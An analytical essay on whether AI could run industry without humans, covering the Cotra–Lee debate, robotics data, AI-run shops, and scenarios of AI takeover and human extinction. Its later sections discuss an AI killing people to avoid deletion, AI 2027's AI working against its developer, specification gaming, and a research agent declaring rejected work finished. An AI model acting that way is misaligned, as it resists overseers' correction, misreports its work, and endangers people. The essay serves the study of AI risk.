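In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his estimates. Vasco Grilo, who shared the interview on a forum, thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That seems fair, since the tables describe what factories could do with unlimited capable labour and contain no evidence about when AI will provide it.

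### A graph or a pipeline?

A common argument against explosive growth is that every part of the economy has to expand in step, so if AI automates a share *s* of the work and the rest stays as it is, total output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half the economy would at most double output. Automating 95%, which leaves Binder's one task in twenty, would multiply it by at most twenty.

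A manufacturing engineer disputed this in a reply to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). He argued that the economy is a network of industries with many connections, and that a group of them can grow without the others. Making ten times as many machine tools does not require ten times as many haircuts. He imagined an automated core of mines, metalworks, machine-tool factories, and makers of wire and electric motors. This core could keep expanding even if AI never replaced any hospital doctors.

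One reader answered that the graph is far too densely connected to separate like this. Almost everything lies within about three steps of steel, concrete, copper wire and many other basic goods. A self-contained industrial region in the Australian outback would need to produce nearly all of these as cheaply as the rest of the world does. It would end up as large as the economy of a big country and contain most of the same industries.

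The engineer agreed that the core would have to be very big, but thought it could be much smaller than the present economy, because most factories make consumer goods. Designers could also remove some jobs that robots do badly. For example, robots struggle with flexible wires, so a car maker can use rigid metal conductors instead. This resembles the NASA group's finding that a factory is easier to close if it uses fewer materials.

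Binder's results partly support both sides. The fastest-growing economy needs few consumer services, as the engineer said, but it still needs a wide range of heavy industry. Nobody has shown that a few sectors would be enough.

The engineer's version has a more serious problem for self-sufficiency, because he expected the core to trade with the ordinary economy for vitamin parts, the things it could not make itself, such as semiconductors and rare earths. With a steady supply of them, the core could outgrow everything around it, but it would still depend on the people who made them. An AI population that had to survive alone would need the chip plants inside the core, along with everything those plants use.

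### An economy without customers

Even if machines could make everything, it may be unclear who would buy it all. One of Binder's readers asked who would want a new car every other day. Another replied that growth would not depend on consumers at all, comparing the automated economy to factories on an alien planet that could keep building more factories whether or not the local animals wanted anything.

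The blogger Scott Alexander imagined such an economy in *Ascended Economy?*. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, and an automated investment fund buys its shares. Eventually it sells batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Production keeps growing but no longer benefits anyone.

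Alexander's simplest case has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. They could go on trading forever, whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. By the Hawkins-Simon condition, this loop can sustain itself only if each robot produces more steel in its working life than it took to build. He did not know whether a whole economy could form such a loop. Binder's calculation suggests that it physically could, given capable enough AI.

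Alexander doubted that companies would form a loop that serves no one, except by accident. The first companies exist to sell things to people, and later ones exist to supply those companies, so nobody ever has a reason to pay for such a loop. He thought the purpose of serving people might still get lost if a hundred companies stood between a mine and the final customer and each had slightly different goals from the next. He also expected superintelligence to arrive before any of this had time to develop.

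But a few people could want almost unlimited production. Countries in an arms race could use every factory they could build, and Binder worries that states with automated economies would no longer need their citizens. This demand would still come from humans. If everyone died, the last human orders would go unpaid, and the mines and factories would continue running only if AI systems kept ordering from one another.

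## How close are AI and robots to running industry alone?

Binder's calculation assumes that AI and robots can do every job in the economy. In a debate published in June 2026, Cotra and Lee disagreed by decades about when that will be true. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years and could well come sooner. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

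Cotra therefore gives self-sufficient AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, while Lee gives it well under 10%. Lee still thinks it will probably happen eventually. He puts more than 40% of the probability between 2046 and 2076, and another 30% to 40% after that.

Cotra had made much the same forecast in January: if a plague killed everyone early in 2036, AIs could probably go on growing and evolving for centuries. She thought this might be true within five years. Her median for production parity is mid-2032, by which time AI should be at or near self-sufficiency, yet in the debate she described her forecast as 50% at ten years. This difference is small compared with her disagreement with Lee, but it suggests that neither date is very exact.

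Lee relies heavily on experience with earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no breakthrough in hardware. Lee couldn't say exactly why, but he suspected a mixture of engineering work, maintenance costs and thin profits.

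A simple delivery robot may be a poor guide to the machines Cotra has in mind, because she expects companies to automate physical work while AI becomes much more intelligent in general. But Starship's history shows that a robot can work well for years without spreading quickly, and Cotra's ten years have to include the time it takes to deploy new robots widely as well as to invent them.

### Brains or bodies?

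Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of limited use mainly because of their "brains", and that the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing robots far more useful. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough good bodies to use them with.

Some of the best evidence for Cotra's view comes from simulations, where a robot still has a limited body but worn joints and flat batteries can't explain its failures. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), describes BEHAVIOR-1K, a test in which AI controls a robot in simulated homes. Its long household tasks come from surveys of what people want robots to do. In the 2025 competition, the best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and achieved about 26% of the required goals. On RLBench,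 a simulated test of 18 short tasks such as stacking items, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time after 100 demonstrations of each task. The AI handled short, familiar movements much better than a long series of them in an unfamiliar room.

Remote control can help show whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, has about 100 humanoids that run for up to 17 hours a day while people steer them from a distance. If a robot can do a job only when a person steers it, its body is good enough for that job but its software is not.

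Lee's case for the importance of bodies begins with the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. He pointed out that dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes exactly the right amount of force. According to Collier's summary of a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, engineers don't have sensors that could record the signals people use to guide their hands, so they have no data on those signals to train a robot with.

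Collier also gave the usual reply, that machines can make up for a missing sense with a different one. The cameras on self-driving cars are worse than human eyes in some ways, but the cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared. Cotra asked whether engineers don't know how to build a great robot hand or just haven't found it profitable, and whether $100 million would be enough to build one.

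If Brooks is right, the problems of robot brains and bodies are partly linked, since robots with poor hands would also collect poor training data. Stanford HAI calls the existing shortage of data the biggest constraint on general-purpose robots, because every example requires a real robot to do something or a detailed simulation, and both are slow and expensive. Language models, by contrast, could learn from billions of pages that people had already written. Robotics companies are trying to overcome the shortage with AI that generates synthetic examples, and with models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movement. One such model, from Physical Intelligence, can control different kinds of robot to fold laundry without being retrained for each task.

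Lee also suggested that steel and plastic may never match some abilities of living tissue. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. Robot fingers also don't heal from cuts as human fingers do. Cotra's other route to self-sufficiency, through small machines that are partly biological, would avoid this limit.

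### A robot that lasts a week

Even a robot with excellent hands would be a poor replacement for a worker if it kept breaking down. Lee contrasted the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and need repairs after a few days. He imagined an elbow motor that wears out every week, sending the robot back to the factory.

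Price is already a much smaller problem than Lee's imagined prototype would suggest. Stanford HAI lists humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree at $4,900 and $13,500, and a household robot from Norway's 1X at about $20,000, or $499 a month. All cost less than the $30,000 Binder assumed for a robot that could replace four workers. But none can yet replace even one worker across a wide range of jobs, so we can learn little from the comparison about the cost of robot labour.

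How long robots last in use is harder to judge. Figure 02, a humanoid made by the American company Figure AI, spent 11 months on the line at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts, about one every 50 seconds. A full-time employee would have worked roughly 1,700 to 1,900 hours in those 11 months, and Binder's robots, which never stop, would have worked about 8,000. BMW's schedule, rather than breakdowns, may have limited Figure 02's hours, and it is unclear from the hours alone how much human attention the robot needed.

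Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once manufacturing takes off, but said that ease of repair improves less predictably.

How soon there could be enough robots depends on how fast production grows and how long each robot lasts. AgiBot alone has made about 10,000 humanoids. If the world made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, it would take a little over 13 years to make the 100 million in Lee's estimate. That is a few years too late for Cotra's forecast, but tripling production every year would take only nine years. If each robot lasted a week and could not be repaired, production would have to double every year for about 20 years before 100 million were working at once.

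A short working life would therefore cause a delay of only about seven years in this example. The factories would then have to replace all 100 million robots every week, which is a bigger problem. Such an economy would almost certainly fail the Hawkins-Simon condition, because making robots would use up more than the robots could produce.

The number of robots needed also matters. Lee conceded that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could keep repairing or replacing them despite weekly breakdowns. He thinks this would be impossible for a whole industrial economy, which would need tens of millions.

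### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies to avoid humanoids for most jobs, because a simpler machine is usually cheaper, tougher and easier to repair. A robot arm fixed to a factory floor might do 90% of a task, and a person could do the rest by carrying a box of parts to it. This arrangement is sensible and could last a long time, so an industry could become highly automated and profitable without getting any closer to running alone.

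Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually take over the remaining tasks, as general-purpose AI did with mental work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods. Then language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because their training covered all of these. Specialised machines have done physical work since the 1700s. Cotra regards self-driving cars as a step towards more general robots because they cope with varied surroundings, though they can only drive. If a robot could learn almost any physical task, engineers would not need a separate invention to automate the last 1% of every job.

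Waymo, Google's sister company, runs the best-known fleet of driverless taxis. Lee observed that ten years ago its software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. By late 2025, according to Stanford HAI, Waymo had about 2,500 driverless cars making around 450,000 trips a week. They drove mostly in places with good weather, and people could take over remotely when necessary.

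Lee thinks driverless-car technology now basically works, but he expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and getting regulators' approval take time. Stanford HAI calls the early safety records of driverless cars promising.

A fleet of driverless cars can be safe on average and still depend on people in the rare situations its software can't handle. Waymo keeps people available for those situations. If nobody were left to take over, a fleet that made the same mistake everywhere might keep making it.

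But Waymo is an imperfect comparison, because people create many of its hardest situations. An AI economy would have no pedestrians or human drivers, and AIs could design its roads and vehicles to work together. Driverless services can also grow quickly. Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu, completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, up 175% in a year. On the whole, the experience with cars fits Lee's view that the last few cases take a long time, but it doesn't show that they take fifty years.

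### What the night shift knows

Chip plants depend on workers who know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Lee thinks Taiwan has thousands of these workers, so he doubts that the rest of humanity could quickly restart the plants if those workers vanished. An AI would have the same difficulty unless somebody had taught it what they knew.

Cotra gave two answers, on-the-job training and trial and error. The training would use reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and is rewarded for success. Lee agreed that people would try to achieve both.

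AIs can learn on the job from human experts only while those experts are still there. Trial and error is safer for AIs that might suddenly be left without humans, but it is wasteful in a chip plant. The AIs may not discover a wrong setting until much later in the process, when it may already have ruined many wafers. They would also have to keep their old chips running while they learned to make new ones.

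Collier suggested that automating chip plants would be far more profitable than automating lunch delivery. Lee wasn't sure, because he assumed that machines already did most of the routine work and that people were there mainly to fix them. He thought replacing the workers would save thousands of salaries but might not make a plant run much faster.

Cotra sees the main attraction as the chance to build more plants. She said AI companies were already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their most advanced chips. Google designs its own AI chips but relies on TSMC to manufacture them. With demand rising, anyone who could build and staff plants faster would make a lot of money.

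Lee agreed that more plants would be valuable but suspected that the main shortage was expertise, which is hard to transfer from Taiwan to America. This seems to strengthen Cotra's case about profit but weaken her case about speed. If a few thousand experts are what limits the supply of chips, an AI with their knowledge would be worth far more than their salaries. Companies would try very hard to build it, but they might not succeed soon.

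The profit argument is weaker further up the supply chain. Collier pointed out that chips depend on thousands of other products, and that companies may have much less reason to automate the production of some of them. A small factory might employ forty people to make a cleaning chemical that a chip plant can't run without. Their wages would barely affect the price of a chip, so nobody would pay for a research programme to replace them.

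Cotra again relies on general-purpose robots here. If the factory could buy a few cheap robots that learned the work themselves, it would not need a research programme. She also argued in January that if the necessary abilities take several more years to develop, earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the industry, and newer systems could quickly replace those. This is plausible for chip designers and AI companies, which like new technology and have money to spend. It is less convincing for the chemical factory, so her argument about profit depends on her argument about general-purpose robots.

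Neither Lee nor Cotra knew how much of a chip plant's physical work people still do. Lee said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view, and Cotra suggested that someone find out how automated TSMC is.

### Research with nobody in charge

Cotra expects AI to speed up its own development and produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data. Her forecast for mines and power stations therefore depends partly on progress in AI research, which doesn't require physical skills. If AI can't yet do good research alone, it will have to improve before this part of her argument applies.

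Tests suggest that AI can't yet do machine-learning research reliably. Even with strong existing methods to learn from and several chances to improve their results, leading AI agents were far from reliably matching methods that people had designed. They were noticeably better at tuning a method than at inventing a new one that held up under controlled testing.

An experiment in July found similar weaknesses. Researchers gave AI agents two unpublished research questions, and the agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. The agents also managed their resources badly, according to R&D World. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, although its own automated reviewer had just rejected the work again. Another spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving roughly 100 hours it couldn't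 use. Both could check their remaining time and money at any point. The researchers reran one experiment with different software and a stronger version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the same problems appeared.

AI does much better at research when the goal is clear. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single processor. Claude Fable 5 set a record, while two other models made mostly marginal gains. According to the title, Fable also excels at "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose. On a larger scale, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another model's training from a rather vague request. It also reports that,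 according to Anthropic, people now make less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of Anthropic's research.

These results are compatible if the few decisions people still make are the important ones. An AI company whose models made 95% of its decisions could still depend completely on the people making the other 5%, much as Lee's mine needs one person for the last 1% of the work. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra allowed that tens of thousands of agents writing "horrendous slop code" might still make slight progress on AI over several years. That would count as adequacy, but the rest of her forecast depends on rapid progress.

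Running industry also requires more reliability than a research contest does. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why GPT-6 doesn't yet count as AGI, reports that the model can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Even 80% is low for essential work, because ten jobs in a row would all succeed only about one time in nine unless something caught and corrected the failures.

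### An AI shopkeeper

Running a small shop is more like running a factory than solving a mathematical problem is, because in both, stock runs out, suppliers make mistakes and the work never ends. In January, Cotra cited running a vending machine at a profit as an example of something Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, which tests AI safety. The store lost money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked the AI into selling them cubes of tungsten, an expensive metal, for a tiny fraction of their value.

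In the second phase, newer models ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London and had software to keep track of customers. Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, but that a wide gap remained between a capable system and a completely robust one. This is real progress on the task Cotra chose, though customers could still manipulate the AI. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI running a similar machine to give away all its stock.

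Andon Labs then gave AI agents whole businesses to run. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna (unrelated to the OpenAI model of that name) received $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying that Luna hired people because it knew it needed them. Andon Labs aims to have no human decision-makers, but people still do the physical work (Fortune, 2026).

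People have made some of the decisions too. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so Andon Labs had to tell it to search its own records. Company staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A co-founder thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

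By September the shop's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Felix Carson, one of the clerks, said it was almost as though he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Carson could ignore the request, but a robot under Luna's control might have tried to pull the cover off.

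A café in Stockholm had similar trouble under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Mona began well, arranging electricity, internet access, outdoor seating permits and accounts with wholesalers. Then it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode, according to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, and on some days it forgot to order bread in time.

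Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in about its first month. Some of that spending was for setup, but the café was still unprofitable in November. On most days customers made fewer than ten purchases, and running the AI often cost as much as the day's takings or more, according to Tuutti (2026) in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

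These trials don't prove that AI can't run a business. Plenty of cafés lose money under human managers, Andon Labs had no human-run shop for comparison, and stronger models have come out since the shops opened. Profit also isn't the right measure for an AI population that would have no customers. The forgotten orders are more relevant, because a power company that forgot which spare parts it had ordered would eventually run out of an essential one. Andon Labs blamed them on a limit on how much text Mona could process at once, and Cotra also names learning on the job and flexible memory as abilities that AI agents still lack.

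Besides making coffee, the baristas caught the AI's mistakes. They knew that eggs explode and noticed when the bread hadn't arrived. In Buterin's thought experiment there would be no humans to do this, so the AI would have to catch such mistakes itself.

### What would change their minds?

Collier asked both of them what they would watch over the next two or three years. Lee named the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. If these improved faster than he expected, he would bring his forecast forward. He thought very cheap and reliable robots could do most jobs even with clumsy hands, if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

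Cotra wanted graphs of how good robot hands were getting and how many humanoid robots companies were making. She would also watch the AI that controls the robots. In 2025, Google DeepMind released videos of robots that could cope with small changes in their surroundings, and she expected this technology to improve noticeably within a couple of years. If it didn't improve at all, she would expect robots to take longer to make AI self-sufficient.

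Cotra and Lee would draw different conclusions from a boom in specialised machines. Suppose that by 2029 robot arms and driverless trucks had taken over much of the work in mines and chip plants, but companies still bought few humanoids. Cotra would count this as progress because machines would be doing more of the work. Lee would take it as a sign that people will remain essential, because he regards humanoids as the "canary in the coal mine" for replacing workers entirely.

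Cotra's forecast is also harder to refute than Lee's. Even if robots fell short of her expectations, a superintelligence might still invent tiny self-replicating machines, and she doesn't think anyone can put a very low probability on that. Several bad years for robotics would be evidence against only part of her forecast, while several very good years would be strong evidence against Lee's.

The indicators that are easiest to track favor Cotra so far, since robot prices are falling and production is rising. Repair costs, which matter most to Lee, are much harder to check. Stanford HAI notes that robot companies mostly announce future plans and intended uses rather than verified results. Manufacturers could do more to settle the disagreement by publishing how many hours their robots work between repairs, and how much human help the robots need, than by cutting prices again.

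## Must AI be self-sufficient before it can take over or kill everyone?

AI could take over the world while it still depended on people to mine copper and repair power lines. If it killed everyone at that stage, it would probably destroy itself too. Cotra cares about self-sufficiency partly for this reason. She argues that AIs would have to reach it before they "actually wipe out every last person".

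AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set out the argument in more detail in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". AI Impacts pointed out that the AI might not win even if humans lost in this way, because it would soon lose its electricity with nobody to run the grid. Even if it kept the power on, its chips would last only about five to seven years.

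An AI that wants to keep existing therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive until it can replace them. But this protects people only if the AI does want to keep existing, correctly judges how much it depends on them, and is the one deciding whether they die.

### Would an AI care about surviving?

The usual reason to expect AI to value survival is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if one still exists. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot with only that goal would need to survive only until it delivered the coffee, but an AI with plans for the next thousand years would need to survive that long, which gives it a reason to look after whoever keeps it running.

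Some philosophers doubt that this tells us much about what an AI would do. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), J. Dmitri Gallow analysed an agent with randomly chosen desires and found that it would tend to preserve those desires and keep its options open, but that "we should not give better than even odds" to its choosing what promotes its survival. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent achieve its goals. For example, most people's plans would go better if they owned a bank, but very few try to acquire one.

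Gallow's odds are not a forecast, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Training might also make a group of AIs want to survive even if its members don't. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and several colleagues, describes an AI whose individual copies don't mind being switched off, because it happens to them all the time. The copies as a group do try to preserve the group, much as a company tries to preserve itself.

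If an AI didn't care about surviving, its dependence on people would not restrain it. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would have less reason to kill us, because the long-term goals that make survival valuable also make it worth seizing the world's resources. This is a good answer for the kind of AI people most often fear. It doesn't cover an AI that kills for some other reason, and AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide.

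Even an AI that strongly wants to survive might kill the people it depends on. Suppose it expects its developers to delete it next week and gives itself a 1% chance of avoiding this. If it thinks it would have a 5% chance of rebuilding after everyone died, killing everyone would improve its chance of survival, although it would probably perish either way. It could make this choice while still far from self-sufficient. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that in many situations no general idea of power ranks all of an agent's options. Deciding whether to act early or wait may be one of those situations, since killing people would remove both those who could switch the AI off and those who repair it.

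### Rebuilding from what is left

An AI could kill everyone first and become self-sufficient later, as long as it did so before the things we left behind ran out. For example, the only survivor might be one AI of human ability that controls two robots remotely and runs on a chip connected to a solar panel, so it doesn't need the grid. Each time the robots salvaged another chip and panel, the AI could run another copy of itself, and the robots might also build more robots from scrap.

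A population this small would have a large supply of spare chips. If each chip lasted five years in use and unused chips didn't decay, a data centre with 100,000 of them could supply an AI that used 100 at a time for 5,000 years. Unused chips would decay, but the robots would probably be a problem much sooner. The story assumes robots that can take apart a data centre and build copies of themselves, while today's best systems fail at most long household tasks in simulation. It also assumes that a self-sufficient machine economy can grow from a very small start, and nobody knows how small that start could be.

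A reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it didn't consider how an AI that really wanted to solve these problems would approach them, and so missed obvious partial solutions. This seems fair. The post shows that killing everyone would be a gamble for an AI that had not replaced its human workers, but the odds would depend on how inventive the AI was and what equipment it had.

The AI might also misjudge those odds. AI Impacts argues that it could be confident of rebuilding its supply chain only if it had practised every part of the work, just as a person with good hands still has to learn a trade. A careful AI would practise first, but one as overconfident as the research agent that declared its rejected project finished could kill everyone before finding out that it couldn't make parts it needed, such as ball bearings.

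### Deaths that no AI chose

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible human extinctions by who intended them: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, an individual, or the AI itself. An AI's interest in its own survival is a direct safeguard only in the last case. In one of the paper's stories, countries hand their defence to fleets of drones with fixed rules for retaliation. One border violation sets off another until the war has killed almost everyone, without any AI considering whether it could survive without humans.

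Such a war might still leave survivors. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that none of their scenarios could happen by accident, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99% of us would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

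Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to get people's help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need this last ability because it would still have to kill the survivors after society had begun to collapse.

This is a better reason to link extinction with self-sufficiency than the AI's wish to live, since it also applies to an AI that doesn't mind dying. If the AI lost power a week after cities collapsed, some people would probably outlive it. But Vermeer's requirement is weaker than Cotra's, because the AI would only have to outlast the remaining humans, and stored fuel and spare parts might be enough for that.

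Critch and Tsimerman describe an extinction that nobody intends. In their scenario, robots become the main producers and consumers, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. People have too little money or political power to stop this, and most of them starve. Unlike a sudden accident, this process can continue for years, because the machine economy doesn't depend on the people who are dying. Vermeer's claim about accidents seems reasonable for the three threats his team examined, but it doesn't rule out this slower kind of extinction.

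In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any realistic way to influence the future. They argue that evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. An AI that still needed people would have trouble causing extinction, but it might well cause collapse or disempowerment.

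### Ruling people who still do the work

Human rulers have always depended on their subjects for food, buildings and repairs, and this has not prevented tyranny. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work.

The Existential Risk Observatory accused RAND of overlooking this. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it notes that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about 0.01% of the population. The group argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The Dutch example illustrates how few deaths a takeover might involve, but it doesn't show how an AI would reach a position like that of the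 German army, which had already invaded.

The number of people an AI needs would affect how it could rule them. Cotra told Lee that it matters whether the number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. If AI depends on tens of millions of people, as she guesses it does now, it would have to control something like a large country and keep essential workers coming to work, including many who hated it. Once it needed only thousands or hundreds, she thinks, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

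If an AI needed 1,000 people who only had to follow instructions, one volunteer in every eight million people would be enough. If only 5,000 people in the world had the knowledge it needed, it would have to persuade one in five of them. Those 5,000 could do it great harm by refusing to work, but they would be much easier to find and threaten than millions of labourers.

Many people might help an AI without being threatened or loyal to it. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* observes that people are already building the power stations, chips and mines that a power-hungry AI would want. An electrician can install a transformer for a data centre without approving of the AI inside or knowing what it plans to do.

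### Takeover first, robots later

AI 2027 shows how an AI could use human labour to become independent of humans. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps racing against China even though its AI shows signs of working against the company. The AI's successor, Agent-5, becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In this ending, people probably have their last plausible chance of controlling their own future in December 2027, when the AI still has no robot economy.

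People then help it build one. In 2028 the United States and China create special economic zones for new factories, and high salaries attract workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere. Agent-5 directs every detail of their construction work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month, a hundred times as many as AgiBot has made in total. The zones still trade with the human economy, which lets them grow faster than they could alone. The AI kills everyone only when it no longer needs them, in mid-2030, about two and a half years after people lost control.

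In this story, tracking progress towards self-sufficiency would have warned people about extinction but not about takeover. The robots would also have been easy to count. AI Impacts considers this visibility a safeguard, since people would notice an AI practising chip-making or grid repair more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly predicts that people would see an ordinary robot infrastructure and attack it before it was complete. But visibility protects people only if they object to what they see, and in AI 2027 everyone sees the robots and investors put trillions of dollars into making more.

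The AI Futures Project, the group behind this fictional scenario, is highly uncertain about it. The group called the scenario's pace of AI progress during 2027 roughly its median guess, and thought progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. In 2026 it reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is still later than in the story. The events could still happen in the order described even if all the dates are wrong.

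In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin disputed the scenario's ending. He thought the killing was far from certain to succeed if humans also had advanced AI to defend themselves, a possibility the story largely leaves out. His objection applies to any version of the extinction argument, because self-sufficiency would remove an AI's reason to keep people alive without giving it the means to kill them.

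### How much protection does our labour give us?

As long as AI needs people, people can in principle refuse to work for it. *The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, estimates that even a superintelligence would depend on the human-run chip supply chain for at least 10 to 20 years. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, has more than 5,000 suppliers. A leading chip plant costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

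Even with the right machines, a company can struggle to make advanced chips. Samsung uses the same ASML equipment as its Taiwanese rival TSMC and has a comparable research budget, but by the post's figures, about half of Samsung's most advanced chips worked in 2025, compared with more than 90% of TSMC's. American engineers need 12 to 18 months of training in Taiwan before they can help run TSMC's plant in Arizona. The post attributes the gap between the companies to tacit knowledge. It argues that an AI that seized power by force would lose this knowledge, because nobody can extract it from people who won't cooperate.

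That last claim is too strong. Imprisoned engineers designed aircraft for Stalin, so people can do highly skilled work for a regime they have good reason to hate. Refusing to make chips would also take a long time to have much effect, since existing chips would last for years. Shutting down power stations would work almost at once, but people need electricity too.

Our dependence on AI could make any such strike harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that essential infrastructure and markets could come to rely so heavily on AI that removing it would risk their collapse, while people lost the skills to run things themselves. A country that took AI out of its armed forces might be defenceless against one that didn't. People and AI could then do each other great damage, and it is far from obvious that the AI would give in first.

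Competition also gives people a reason to give up their leverage. A company that replaces its workers with robots keeps the savings, while the loss of human bargaining power falls on everyone. Binder doubts that governments could prevent this for long. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. In an economy that doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Even if the two countries agreed to give up the robots, they would have to stop every other country from using them.

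*The Silicon Leash* replies that automation could destroy the supply chain before AI learned to replace it. Office workers would lose their jobs, spending would collapse, and underused chip plants would close. In its scenario, yearly spending on chips falls from $656 billion in 2024 to $334 billion in 2035, barely above the $300 billion it considers necessary. On this view, people and AI both have good reason to cooperate. But the forecast rests on a series of guesses, and for now AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make.

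AI's dependence on our labour therefore probably gives us some protection against deliberate extinction, but much less against takeover. How long that protection lasts depends partly on whether Cotra or Lee is right about robots. Cotra wants people to introduce measures to align and control AI before it becomes self-sufficient. She adds that a model attempting a takeover today would have to try to become less dependent on people, and that we could watch for signs of this.

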